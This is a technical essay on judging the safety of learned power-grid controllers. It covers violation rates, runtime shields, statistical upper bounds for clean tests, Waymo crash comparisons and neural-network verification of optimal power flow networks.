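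These results contain some inconsistencies. The paper gives a test length of 864 steps, which is shorter than the average survival time it reports for its own controller. It also combines the overload and voltage violation rates into a single safety cost, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Applying those weights to the published rates for the plain reinforcement-learning baseline gives 2.94, but the paper reports 2.58. Readers can detect the second discrepancy only because the paper also reports the two rates separately.

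### The 118-bus task in PowerZooJax

The benchmark by Pan and colleagues is detailed enough to show how much the choice of measure matters. In the 118-bus task described earlier, the controller chooses which generators to run but only suggests how much each should produce. An optimizer then sets the actual outputs, treating the line ratings as constraints and following the controller's suggestions where it can. An overload therefore means either that the optimizer had no solution within the ratings, for instance because the controller had switched off necessary generators, or that it stopped before finding one.

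The controllers trained on British demand and wind data from April to December 2025, and the test days came from January to March 2026. Each method had five networks, and each network ran 50 one-day episodes under each set of conditions, giving 250 simulated days, or 12,000 half-hours, per method and set of conditions. The test period has only 90 calendar days, so many of the 250 simulated days must repeat or overlap.

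They also tested two rules that involve no learning. All-On leaves every generator on. Merit Order switches on the cheapest generators first until their capacity covers demand plus a 5% reserve, regardless of line ratings. The table shows the percentage of half-hours with a violation for these rules and the two versions of PPO, under the same three conditions as before.

| Method | Overload, ordinary | Overload, ratings cut | Overload, demand raised | Reserve shortfall, ordinary | Reserve shortfall, ratings cut | Reserve shortfall, demand raised |
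|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| Merit Order | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All-On | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pan and colleagues set a target of zero for both kinds of violation, and no method met it.

These rates don't measure how large the overloads were. The researchers also report a thermal cost, which adds up the megawatts above each line's rating. On ordinary days, the daily mean was 247.67 for PPO and 1.76 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO had overloads in six times as many half-hours, but its thermal cost was about 140 times as high. The average overloaded half-hour therefore had an excess of roughly 14.5 MW for PPO and 0.6 MW for PPO-Lagrangian. An excess of 0.6 MW is small for a transmission grid, so PPO-Lagrangian's 5.9% overload rate might be much lower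 if Pan and colleagues had ignored excesses below, say, 1 MW.

The thermal cost also varied widely from day to day. Pan and colleagues write that PPO's worst tenth of episodes had costs more than ten times the mean. Some episodes in that tenth may have had costs that high, but their average cannot have, because costs are never negative and the worst 10% of days would then add up to more than the total for all days. For nonnegative costs, CVaR can be at most the mean divided by $\alpha$, which is 2,477 here. Reporting the actual CVaR would have shown how much of PPO's thermal cost came from its worst days.

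### Comparing controllers on the same scenarios

All-On keeps every generator available, at great expense, and still had overloads under all three conditions. An overload during a test therefore does not by itself show that a learned controller made a mistake. The conditions may have made an overload unavoidable, or been so difficult that any reasonable controller would have failed.

With demand raised by 15%, PPO-Lagrangian had overloads in 8.9% of half-hours and All-On in 7.5%. If All-On had overloads only in half-hours when PPO-Lagrangian did too, PPO-Lagrangian failed alone in 1.4% of half-hours. If the two never failed in the same half-hour, it failed alone in 8.9%. The published averages fit either case. A tester could find out by running both controllers on the same days and counting the half-hours in which both failed, only one failed, or neither did.

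When Pan and colleagues cut the line ratings instead, the gap was much wider, with overloads in 15.6% of half-hours under PPO-Lagrangian and 5.0% under All-On. If both ran on the same days, at least 10.6% of half-hours had an overload under PPO-Lagrangian but not under All-On. Most of PPO-Lagrangian's overloads in that test were therefore avoidable, although avoiding them the way All-On does would have cost about a quarter more.

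A result of zero violations also has to be compared with what happens without the controller. On the 141-bus network with the wider voltage band, leaving all twelve devices idle also produced no violations, so the result doesn't show that the learned controllers helped. With the narrower band, voltages were outside the limits 18% of the time with the devices idle, compared with 10% for the best learned controllers.

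A baseline computed with knowledge of the future can show which violations were avoidable in principle. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues calculated the best charging schedule for each test day using the actual times when vehicles would arrive and leave. They confirmed that every day had a schedule that avoided all overloads while giving drivers, on average, at least 95% of the charge they expected. That information is not available to a controller in use, so an overload in their test could still result from missing information rather than a poor decision.

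### Whether brief violations matter

Some limits exist to prevent harm that takes time to develop. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues note that transformer loading guides permit short, moderate overloads, depending on how hot the transformer already is. Integrated excess is a better indicator of this kind of harm than a count of violations, but they stress that it is only a proxy because they did not model the transformer's temperature.

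Kamal, Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about frequency in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026). They trained a neural network to control wind turbines on a microgrid, a small grid that can run by itself. When demand suddenly rises, the turbines can release energy stored in their spinning blades to slow the fall in frequency. The network learned by imitating an optimizer that was given full information about each disturbance and used as little turbine effort as possible while keeping the frequency above a safety limit.

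An optimizer like this leaves almost no margin, since keeping the frequency above the limit would take extra effort. A small imitation error can then push the frequency below the limit. In tests on a simplified model of the microgrid, the frequency fell slightly below the limit in some cases. Kamal and colleagues argue that such dips typically do not matter because they are too short to trip the relays that shed load, which act only if the frequency stays in the trip region for longer than a set delay.

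The argument is plausible, but it depends on several assumptions:

- Every relevant relay has a delay, and every dip is shorter than it. Kamal and colleagues do not give relay settings, or say how many dips occurred and how long they lasted.
- Load-shedding relays are the only equipment that a dip could affect. If a generator had faster protection of its own, it could disconnect during the dip and make the frequency fall further.
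- The simplified model predicts the length of a dip accurately. An error of a fraction of a second could matter if the delay is short.

The researchers also ran a more detailed simulation with three sizes of disturbance, up to 0.75 MW. The largest disturbance took the frequency down to about 59.35 hertz without the neural network, but only to about 59.5 hertz, the safety limit, with it. This is good evidence that the network helps, but three disturbances are too few to show how often brief dips would occur or how long they would last.

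Testers could check the argument by including the relays in the simulation and counting how often they trip. They could also report the longest unbroken violation in each scenario, which no measure in the table above captures. Both approaches require short time steps, because a half-hourly simulation like the one in PowerZooJax would miss a two-second frequency dip.

Kamal and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of training against a stricter limit than the real one. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues trained their controller this way, to stay 5% below each transformer's limit. Removing that margin in a shorter training run improved service without a clear increase in overloads, so they credit most of the safety improvement to learning rather than to the margin.

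### Counting the shield's interventions

If a controller runs with a runtime safety filter, the filter may be the main reason a test records no violations. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tested robots that had learned tasks by copying demonstrations. The robots had no violations with the filter on, but with it off they were in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and every run contained at least one violation.

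A tester can measure how much a controller depends on its shield with the intervention rate, which *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines in essence as

$$\text{IR} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d}\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x) \notin \mathcal{U}(x)]\big]$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the action that the controller proposes in state $x$, $\mathcal{U}(x)$ is the set of actions that the shield allows there, and $d$ is the distribution of states that the system visits with the shield on. In words, it is the share of decisions that the shield overrides. A high rate means that the controller and the shield often disagree about what is safe.

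The size of the interventions matters too. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues added a final step that scales back charging whenever the requested power might overload a transformer. With this step, both Round-Robin and a version of their learned controller had no overloads on the single-transformer test, but it cut the energy delivered by Round-Robin by 1.9% and by the learned controller by only 0.035%. Without it, Round-Robin had overloads on 49 of the 100 days, and the learned controller on fewer than 1%. Round-Robin would therefore be much more dangerous if the protection failed or used a wrong estimate of household demand.

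Shields can also fail when every available action breaks some rule. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) tested a learned policy for a team of delivery robots. The policy caused a violation in every episode without a safety filter, and in 11% to 65% of episodes with an improved filter, depending on the test conditions. The study traced 466 violations in its filter tests, and each began within a second of a conflict between safety constraints.

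Even when a safety filter does not prevent a violation, it may make it less severe. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a robot had to handle an open bag without spilling the contents. A learned safety filter reduced the number of violations by 64% when added to a weak controller. The paper also reports how often each method spilled more than a given percentage of the bag. Without the filter, the weak controller often spilled around 85%. With it, all but one of the remaining spills were under 5%, and the exception was 24%.

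The intervention rate does not estimate how often the controller would cause violations without the shield. An overly cautious shield blocks many harmless actions, which raises the rate. A shield also changes which states the system reaches, so one early intervention may prevent a long series of later problems. In simulation, testers can avoid this difficulty by rerunning the same scenarios with the shield off and reporting the violations with and without it.

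## What zero or few violations prove

A learned controller that breaks a limit on 1% of days has about a 60% chance of passing a 50-day test without a violation. A clean result can therefore show that the true rate is probably below some figure, but not that it is zero. That figure depends mainly on how many independent scenarios the test contained.

The "true rate" here is the probability of failure, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines as the chance that a system breaks its specification when disturbances follow a stated probability model. For a grid, the disturbances are load deviations and outages, and the model is whatever program generates the test scenarios. Any limit calculated from a test applies to that program's scenarios, not directly to a real grid.

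### The limit for a clean test

Let $p$ be the probability that the controller causes a violation in one scenario drawn at random. If the $n$ scenarios in a test are independent, the chance that none of them contains a violation is $(1-p)^n$. This chance shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which it has shrunk to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

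| Scenarios, all without a violation | Exact 95% upper limit | $3/n$ | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 1 in 7 |
| 250 | 1.19% | 1.2% | 1 in 84 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 1 in 1,670 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% | 1 in 334,000 |

If the true violation rate were above the limit, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no violations. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. The limit is also not an estimate of the rate. Any controller with no violations in 20 scenarios gets the same limit of 13.9%, whether it is perfect or mediocre and lucky.

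The rule also helps in planning a test. Showing that a violation happens less than once in $T$ days takes about $3T$ days without a violation. If a grid operator wants evidence that a controller will cause a blackout less than once in ten years, the test needs about 11,000 independent simulated days (30 years) with no blackouts. If one occurs, the test has to be longer.

### When there are a few violations

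The Clopper-Pearson limit, which two statisticians published in 1934, extends the same reasoning to a test with $k$ violations. The upper limit is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ violations or fewer. With $k=0$ the sum is just $(1-p)^n$, which gives the equation above. For large tests, the limit is roughly $3.0/n$ with no violations, $4.7/n$ with one, $6.3/n$ with two and $7.8/n$ with three.

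Many publications give a two-sided interval instead, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The upper end for a test with no violations is then about $3.7/n$. Upper bounds from two studies are directly comparable only if both studies used the same kind of interval.

The more familiar Gaussian interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, is unreliable for rare events. With no violations, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% even if the test included only five scenarios. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper on how far self-driving cars must drive to demonstrate their safety, criticizes several earlier calculations for using the Gaussian distribution when crash numbers are low.

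Pan and colleagues tested each method on their battery and solar task for 150 one-day episodes, using ordinary held-out days. The plain learned controllers had no voltage violations, while the version trained with an explicit safety constraint had a violation in one half-hour out of 7,200. The upper limits on the share of days with a violation are 2.0% for the plain controllers and 3.1% for the constrained one, so a single violation doesn't show which is safer. The test with a narrower voltage band is more informative, because violations were common there and the constrained version clearly had more of them.

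### A grid controller that survived 20 outages

Malik tested a hierarchical controller in which a neural network proposes actions and the one-step shield described earlier checks them. According to the paper's appendix, the network could only do nothing or disconnect a single line. Malik trained it on a grid with 14 substations, then forced a line out of service and recorded how long the grid stayed up in 20 episodes of up to 200 steps.

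| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Shield interventions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 50 | 121% | None (no shield) |
| PPO with a shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical controller with a shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

Malik doesn't report the number of failures, but an average of 200 is possible only if all 20 episodes reached the maximum. With no failures in 20 episodes, the upper limit on the failure rate is 13.9%, so the controller might survive every such outage or fail after about one in seven.

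Twenty episodes are enough to compare it with plain PPO. PPO survived for 1,007 steps in total, so at most five of its episodes reached 200 steps and at least 15 failed. Two equally good controllers would be very unlikely to differ that much by chance. But a test this small can still leave a lot of uncertainty about how often the better controller fails.

The 13.9% is also valid only if the episodes are independent draws from the outages of interest. Malik does not list which lines were disconnected. If each episode picked one at random from the grid's 20 lines and transformers, the test probably missed about seven of them. Disconnecting each one in turn would take the same number of episodes and cover them all, at least under one set of demand conditions.

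The shield gives little reason for more confidence than the count does, although Malik argues that it enforces safety regardless of how good the learned policy is. The second row of the table shows average peak loading of 114% with a shield in place. Blocking actions doesn't remove an overload that the outage itself has caused. The hierarchical controller's shield intervened only about five times in 4,000 decisions, so the good result must come mostly from the actions the network proposed, or from the grid staying within its limits without them. The paper doesn't include a do-nothing baseline, which would have separated those two explanations.

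Malik's other tests show that the number of failures can't always be worked out from an average. On an unfamiliar grid, the controller survived for an average of 190.2 out of 200 steps over 20 episodes, a total loss of 196 steps. One episode may have collapsed almost immediately, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 21.6%, or all 20 may have ended about ten steps early, which would mean the controller failed every time.

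On a large 118-bus grid, the hierarchical controller again survived every episode, which Malik presents as evidence that the architecture generalizes. Plain PPO, without the hierarchy or the shield, also survived every episode, and its average peak loading was 88%, compared with 87% for the full system. The tables for this grid don't state the number of episodes. If it was the paper's default of five, surviving all of them gives an upper limit of 45% on the failure rate per episode.

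### Days, half-hours and trained networks

Counting smaller units makes a test look larger. In the 118-bus task of Pan and colleagues, the five networks trained with PPO-Lagrangian had no reserve shortfalls on ordinary held-out days. That zero supports very different claims:

| Unit | Number observed | 95% upper limit | What has to be independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hour | 12,000 | 0.025% of half-hours | Every half-hour |
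| Day, all five networks together | 250 | 1.2% of days | Every day, for every network |
| Day, one particular network | 50 | 5.8% of days | That network's days |
| Trained network | 5 | 45% of networks | The training runs |

The first row is the most tempting to quote, but it is hardest to defend because half-hours on the same day share the same weather, similar demand and mostly the same generators. If a controller leaves too little reserve at 5 p.m., it will probably still be short at 5:30. In the extreme case, every shortfall would last all day, and the 12,000 half-hours would contain only as much information as 250 days. The limit would then be 1.2% of half-hours, 48 times the limit in the first row.

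Most cases lie somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians use an approximate formula for the effective number of independent observations,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of observations in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between two observations in the same group. Here $n$ is 12,000 and $m$ is 48. With $\rho$ at 0.1, the effective number is about 2,100 and the limit is 0.14%. With $\rho$ at 0.5, it is about 490 and the limit is 0.6%. Unfortunately, a test with no violations contains no information about how violations cluster, so the tester has to take $\rho$ from somewhere else, such as a worse controller that did have shortfalls. Counting whole days avoids the problem.

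Whether to use the second or third row depends on the question. Someone studying the training method can reasonably pool the five networks. A grid operator would install only one, and has 50 days of evidence about it. Safe results from the other four don't rule out an unusual weakness in that one. The last row applies to someone who plans to train a new network by the same method. Five good networks out of five are compatible with a method that produces a bad network 45% of the time.

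Even 250 may overstate the number of independent days. The researchers compared methods on matched episodes, and if all five networks faced the same 50 days, none was tested on any dangerous kind of day missing from those 50. The days also all came from one winter, so repeating the tests would not show how the networks handle summer conditions, and neighboring days often share a cold spell or a windy week.

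### Correcting for how often each kind of day occurs

If a test contains more outages than a real grid would experience, its overall violation rate needs a correction.

Suppose a tester simulates 1,900 ordinary days with no violations and 100 outage days with two. The pooled rate is 2 in 2,000, or 1 in 1,000. On the real grid, however, an outage happens on only one day in 200. To estimate the real rate, the tester multiplies the rate for each kind of day by how often that kind occurs and adds the results:

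$$\hat{p} = 0.995 \times \frac{0}{1{,}900} + 0.005 \times \frac{2}{100} = 0.0001$$

The reweighted rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the pooled rate. Importance sampling applies the same kind of correction to individual scenarios.

It would be natural to think that more outage tests are now the priority, because both violations happened there. The upper limits suggest otherwise.

| Type of day | Upper limit in the test | Share of real days | Contribution to the overall limit |
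|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.16% | 99.5% | 0.157% |
| Outage | 6.2% | 0.5% | 0.031% |

Together these come to 0.19%, or about 1 in 530, which is 19 times the estimate. The confidence in this total is at least 90%, since each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being too low. More than four-fifths of the total comes from the ordinary days, which had no violations but are so common that even a tiny undetected failure rate would matter more than the known problem with outages. Testing twice as many ordinary days, still without a violation, would cut the total to about 0.11%. Testing more outage days, however many, could not bring it below 0.157%.

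An engineer might still choose to study outages first, because finding the causes of the two violations could lead to a fix. Ordinary days may also seem safe for reasons other than the violation count, for instance because no line went above 60% of its rating on any of them. The engineer should state such reasons openly instead of treating the zero count as proof of safety.

### Choosing the best controller on the test set

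The limits above apply to a controller that the developer chose before looking at the test results. Suppose instead that a developer has ten controllers, tests each on 50 scenarios, and picks one that had no violations. Suppose also that all ten have a true failure rate of 6%, just above the 5.8% limit for a clean test of this size. Any particular one has a 4.5% chance of passing, as it should with a 95% limit. But the chance that at least one of the ten passes is

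$$1 - \left[1 - (1-p)^n\right]^{10} = 1 - (1 - 0.045)^{10} \approx 37\%$$

if their results are independent. The developer would then quote a limit of 5.8% for a controller that exceeds it, and the procedure would go wrong this way more than a third of the time.

If the number of candidates, $m$, is known and the developer fixed all of them in advance, a simple correction is to use $0.05/m$ instead of 0.05 in the original equation. With ten candidates and 50 scenarios, this raises the limit for the winner from 5.8% to 10%. The correction works even if the candidates tend to fail on the same scenarios. The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates. For large tests, it is roughly $5.3/n$ for ten candidates and $7.6/n$ for 100.

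Repeatedly adjusting a controller in response to its test results raises the limit more than choosing the best of several controllers fixed in advance. The developer's next change can depend on each result, so the candidates include every controller that some sequence of results could have led to. If the developer learns only whether each version passed, 20 tests allow about a million such sequences. With 1,000 scenarios, the limit is 0.3% for one controller fixed in advance, 0.6% for the best of 20 fixed in advance, and 1.7% after 20 rounds of adjustment. The last figure would be higher if the developer saw exact scores. Testing the final controller once on fresh scenarios, as the grid competitions did, brings the limit back to $3/n$.

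### Hundreds of millions of miles

The best-known use of this reasoning is in *Driving to Safety*, where Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked whether test-driving could show that self-driving cars are safe. Their benchmark was human drivers in the United States, where road crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

By the rule of three, a car with no fatal crashes would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show that it is no worse than human drivers. In *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Smith (2018) quotes the passage in which Kalra and Paddock reach this figure. Kalra and Paddock added that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Proving a modest improvement over human drivers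 takes much longer, because the test has to distinguish two similar rates. *Automated Driving System Safety* gives a figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement and attributes it to RAND, the research organization that published Kalra and Paddock's report. No developer at the time had logged much more than a million autonomous miles, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone was not a practical way to show safety.

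A decade later, Waymo has driven about as far as their lowest figure, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It says its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. These figures imply about three such crashes, against an expected 58. The upper limit for three crashes in 271 million miles is about 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Differences in how the two groups report crashes could not plausibly explain a gap of that size. A separate analysis by IIHS, an insurance industry research institute, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, covered about 50 million miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

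Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in any of them, but the results for individual cities are less uniform than these matching figures make them look.

| Area | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | 95% upper limit for Waymo, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
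| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The absence of serious crashes in Los Angeles is strong evidence of a rate below the human one. The rate in Atlanta could still be above the human one despite zero serious crashes, since human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none over the same distance. Austin is borderline, and with a two-sided interval the upper limit on its rate is about equal to the human rate.

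The choice of unit also matters. Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile, because a crash between two human-driven cars adds two vehicles to the human record, while a crash between a Waymo and a human-driven car adds only one to Waymo's. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make its cars look about 1.8 times as bad as they are.

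Waymo does not compare fatality rates, because it considers its mileage too small. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if no fatal crash occurs in those miles. Waymo also accumulated most of its mileage by carrying passengers, after it had decided that the cars were safe enough to do so. So its record doesn't contradict Kalra and Paddock's doubts about demonstrating safety by test-driving before deployment.

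In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5, and that another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had already paused them once that year, after similar incidents in May, and gradually resumed them in late July after making corrections. The company says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

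The good crash record and the ban are compatible. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, and the company says its freeway mileage is still limited. Entering a closed lane without hitting anything also doesn't add to a crash count, though a regulator may treat it as a violation in itself. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from its total mileage. Pooling five trained networks creates the same difficulty. Waymo acknowledges that it combines software versions and says that splitting the data would leave too few miles in each group for a useful comparison. It relies on a separate process to approve each new release.

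### When other knowledge supports a stronger claim

The rule of three assumes the tester knows nothing about the controller except the test result. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another mailing-list discussion, objects to Kalra and Paddock's approach for this reason. Nobody would build a self-driving car without extensive precautions, so the contributor and colleagues prefer to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence developers could justify beforehand.

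The objection is reasonable, and prior knowledge can make an enormous difference. Suppose that an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a controller never fails. If it does fail, the engineer considers every failure rate between 0% and 100% equally likely. After $n$ clean scenarios, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it never fails as

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

With 20 clean scenarios this is 95%. The rule of three could not exclude a failure rate of 13.9% on the same evidence.

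Most of that confidence comes from the assumption about how often a faulty controller fails. If every failure rate is equally likely, a faulty controller will usually fail often, and 20 scenarios will usually expose it. Suppose the engineer instead believes that a faulty controller would fail in one scenario in 1,000. Such a controller would pass a 20-scenario test 98% of the time, and a clean result would raise the probability that the controller never fails from 50% to only 50.5%. The second assumption is more realistic for rare violations, so a short clean test adds almost nothing to what the engineer already believed. The case for safety must rest on prior knowledge, such as a proof or a systematic test of every outage.

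Prior knowledge must also concern the same controller under the same conditions. The contributor agrees with the safety engineer Phil Koopman that such assumptions are "normally wrong" because software and surroundings change. The rule of three needs the same assumptions, but the contributor still finds such calculations useful for showing that evidence is too weak. If the evidence can't support a claim even on the assumption that nothing changes, it certainly can't support the claim when the software or surroundings change.

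Waymo uses knowledge of this sort to study fatal crashes, for which it has driven too few miles. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the Waymo software in place of a driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. If the simulations are accurate, this is good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes that lead people into fatal crashes. It is weaker evidence about mistakes that people rarely make, since those would seldom appear in human crashes.

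Examining near misses is another way to learn more from a clean test. Corso and colleagues describe a measure called robustness, which extends the safety margin to other kinds of specification. Suppose that in 1,000 clean scenarios the peak loading exceeded 80% of the rating 100 times, 85% ten times and 90% once. Each increase of five percentage points in the threshold makes exceeding it ten times rarer. If that pattern continued, the loading would exceed 100% in one scenario in 100,000, which is 1/300 of the 0.3% upper bound given by the rule of three.

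This extrapolation requires the same pattern to hold all the way to the limit, and there are several ways for it to fail:

- The controller may act differently near the limit. A neural network that switches lines can change its decision abruptly, and the new action might cause the overload.
- The violation may have another cause. Line loadings say little about a voltage collapse, and a test without outages can't show what an outage would do.
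- The pattern itself is uncertain because few scenarios come close to the limit. Only one exceeded 90%, and the Clopper-Pearson limit for one in 1,000 is 0.47%. If that were the true rate, each five-point step from 85% upward would roughly halve the frequency, and an overload would occur in about one scenario in 1,000, a hundred times more often than the first extrapolation suggested.

Near misses need much less supporting evidence when they are used as a reason for caution. Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, even after the company's corrections, and that was enough to show that the problem remained. The California regulators did not have to estimate how many such entries would eventually lead to a death.

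## The worst case in a sample and the worst case that exists

A test that finds no violations puts an upper bound on how often a controller is likely to cause them, but not on how severe one could be. Neural-network verification can bound the severity. A verifier proves a statement about every input in a stated range, such as all combinations of loads between 60% and 100% of their maximum, rather than running the network on some of those inputs.

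It helps to keep three numbers apart:

- $v_{\text{sample}}$ is the largest violation among the inputs that somebody tested.
- $v_{\text{true}}$ is the largest violation that any input in the stated range causes.
- $v_{\text{cert}}$ is the certified bound, a figure that no violation in the range can exceed, according to a proof.

As long as the tested inputs lie in the range and the proof is correct, they always come in the same order:

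$$v_{\text{sample}} \le v_{\text{true}} \le v_{\text{cert}}$$

Further testing can only raise $v_{\text{sample}}$, and further computation can only lower $v_{\text{cert}}$. The worst case is known exactly if the two values meet. A large gap means that either the test missed a serious violation or the proof gives too high a bound, and we can't tell which from the two values alone.

### Encoding a network exactly

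The clearest results come from neural networks that imitate optimal power flow (OPF), the calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings for meeting demand within the grid's limits. The network takes the load at each bus and returns a setting for each generator. It is much faster than a conventional solver, but its settings may break the grid's limits.

Most of these networks consist of layers of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's outputs and passes on $h = \max(0, z)$. An optimizer can handle weighted sums easily, so the difficulty is the kink at zero. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, dealt with it by giving each unit a binary variable $b$, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

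$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le z_{\max}\, b, \qquad h \le z - z_{\min}(1-b)$$

Here $z_{\min}$ is a negative number that $z$ never goes below, and $z_{\max}$ is a positive number that it never exceeds. The constraints force $h$ to equal $z$ when $b=1$ and zero when $b=0$. With every unit encoded this way, the optimizer can search the whole range for the loads that cause the largest violation.

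If the search finishes, its answer is exact, and it also returns the loads responsible, so anyone can check the result by running the network on them. If it stops early, it still gives an upper bound. The search can take a long time, because a network with 150 units has up to $2^{150}$ combinations of on and off. The optimizer can rule out most of them in large groups, but *E-Globe* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network.

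### Bounding a network with straight lines

Verifiers for larger networks replace each ReLU with straight lines. If $z$ lies between $\ell$ and $u$, with $\ell$ negative and $u$ positive, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-\ell)}{u-\ell}$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the leading verifier uses these lines. To find an upper bound on a generator setting, it starts at the output and replaces each unit with whichever line errs on the high side. It then works back one layer at a time until it has a linear function of the loads that is never below the network's output. The maximum of that function is easy to find: set each load with a positive coefficient to the top of its range and each load with a negative coefficient to the bottom.

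In a toy network with one load, $x$ is the load deviation, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the generator setting is $y = x + 1 - 2\max(0,x)$. The setting peaks at 1, when $x=0$, which is below the generator's limit of 1.2. Because the ReLU term $\max(0,x)$ is subtracted, an upper bound on $y$ needs a lower bound on the ReLU, given by the line $\alpha x$. With $\alpha = 0$, this gives $y \le x+1$, which can be as high as 2, so the verifier can't yet prove that the limit holds.

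It can then split the range at zero. For negative $x$ the ReLU is exactly 0, so $y = x+1$. For positive $x$ the ReLU is exactly $x$, so $y = 1-x$. In both cases $y$ is at most 1, which proves that the setting never exceeds 1.2. Adjusting $\alpha$ can also help, and in this example $\alpha=0.5$ gives a bound of 1 without any splitting.

On a real network, the verifier keeps splitting the pieces where the bound is still too loose, processing tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor. If it runs out of time before it finishes, the result is inconclusive.

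A proof also depends on the software being correct. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a competition for these tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 problems in the main track, and the organizers counted one of its results as incorrect or missing a counterexample. The fourth-placed tool had 94 such results. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its numbers, so a result very close to a limit could be wrong.

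A proof holds only for the range of inputs it covers. One of the competition's benchmarks tests neural networks for optimal power flow (OPF) on small changes around a load profile with a known solution. A network could pass that test and still fail badly elsewhere in its operating range.

### From yes-or-no proofs to a certified bound

A verifier of this kind checks whether a statement such as "Every violation is at most 4" is true. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, turn the results into a bound with a binary search, which repeatedly checks the midpoint of an interval. The invented example below starts with an interval from 0 to 8.

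| Question | Answer | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Is every violation at most 4? | Proved | 0 to 4 |
| At most 2? | No, one set of loads causes a violation of 2.5 | 2.5 to 4 |
| At most 3.25? | Time ran out | 3.25 to 4 |
| At most 3.625? | Proved | 3.25 to 3.625 |

The certified bound is 3.625, and the true worst case could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.625. The final interval runs only from 3.25 to 3.625 because the timeout raised its lower end without proving that the true value is at least 3.25. A narrow final interval is therefore not evidence that the bound is tight.

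### Exact worst cases in 2020

Venzke and colleagues applied the binary encoding to seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses. They used DC-OPF, a linear approximation that ignores voltage magnitudes. For each grid, they drew 100,000 load patterns in which every load varied separately between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and trained five networks on 80% of them. They then compared the worst violation in the training and test samples with the worst violation anywhere in the load range.

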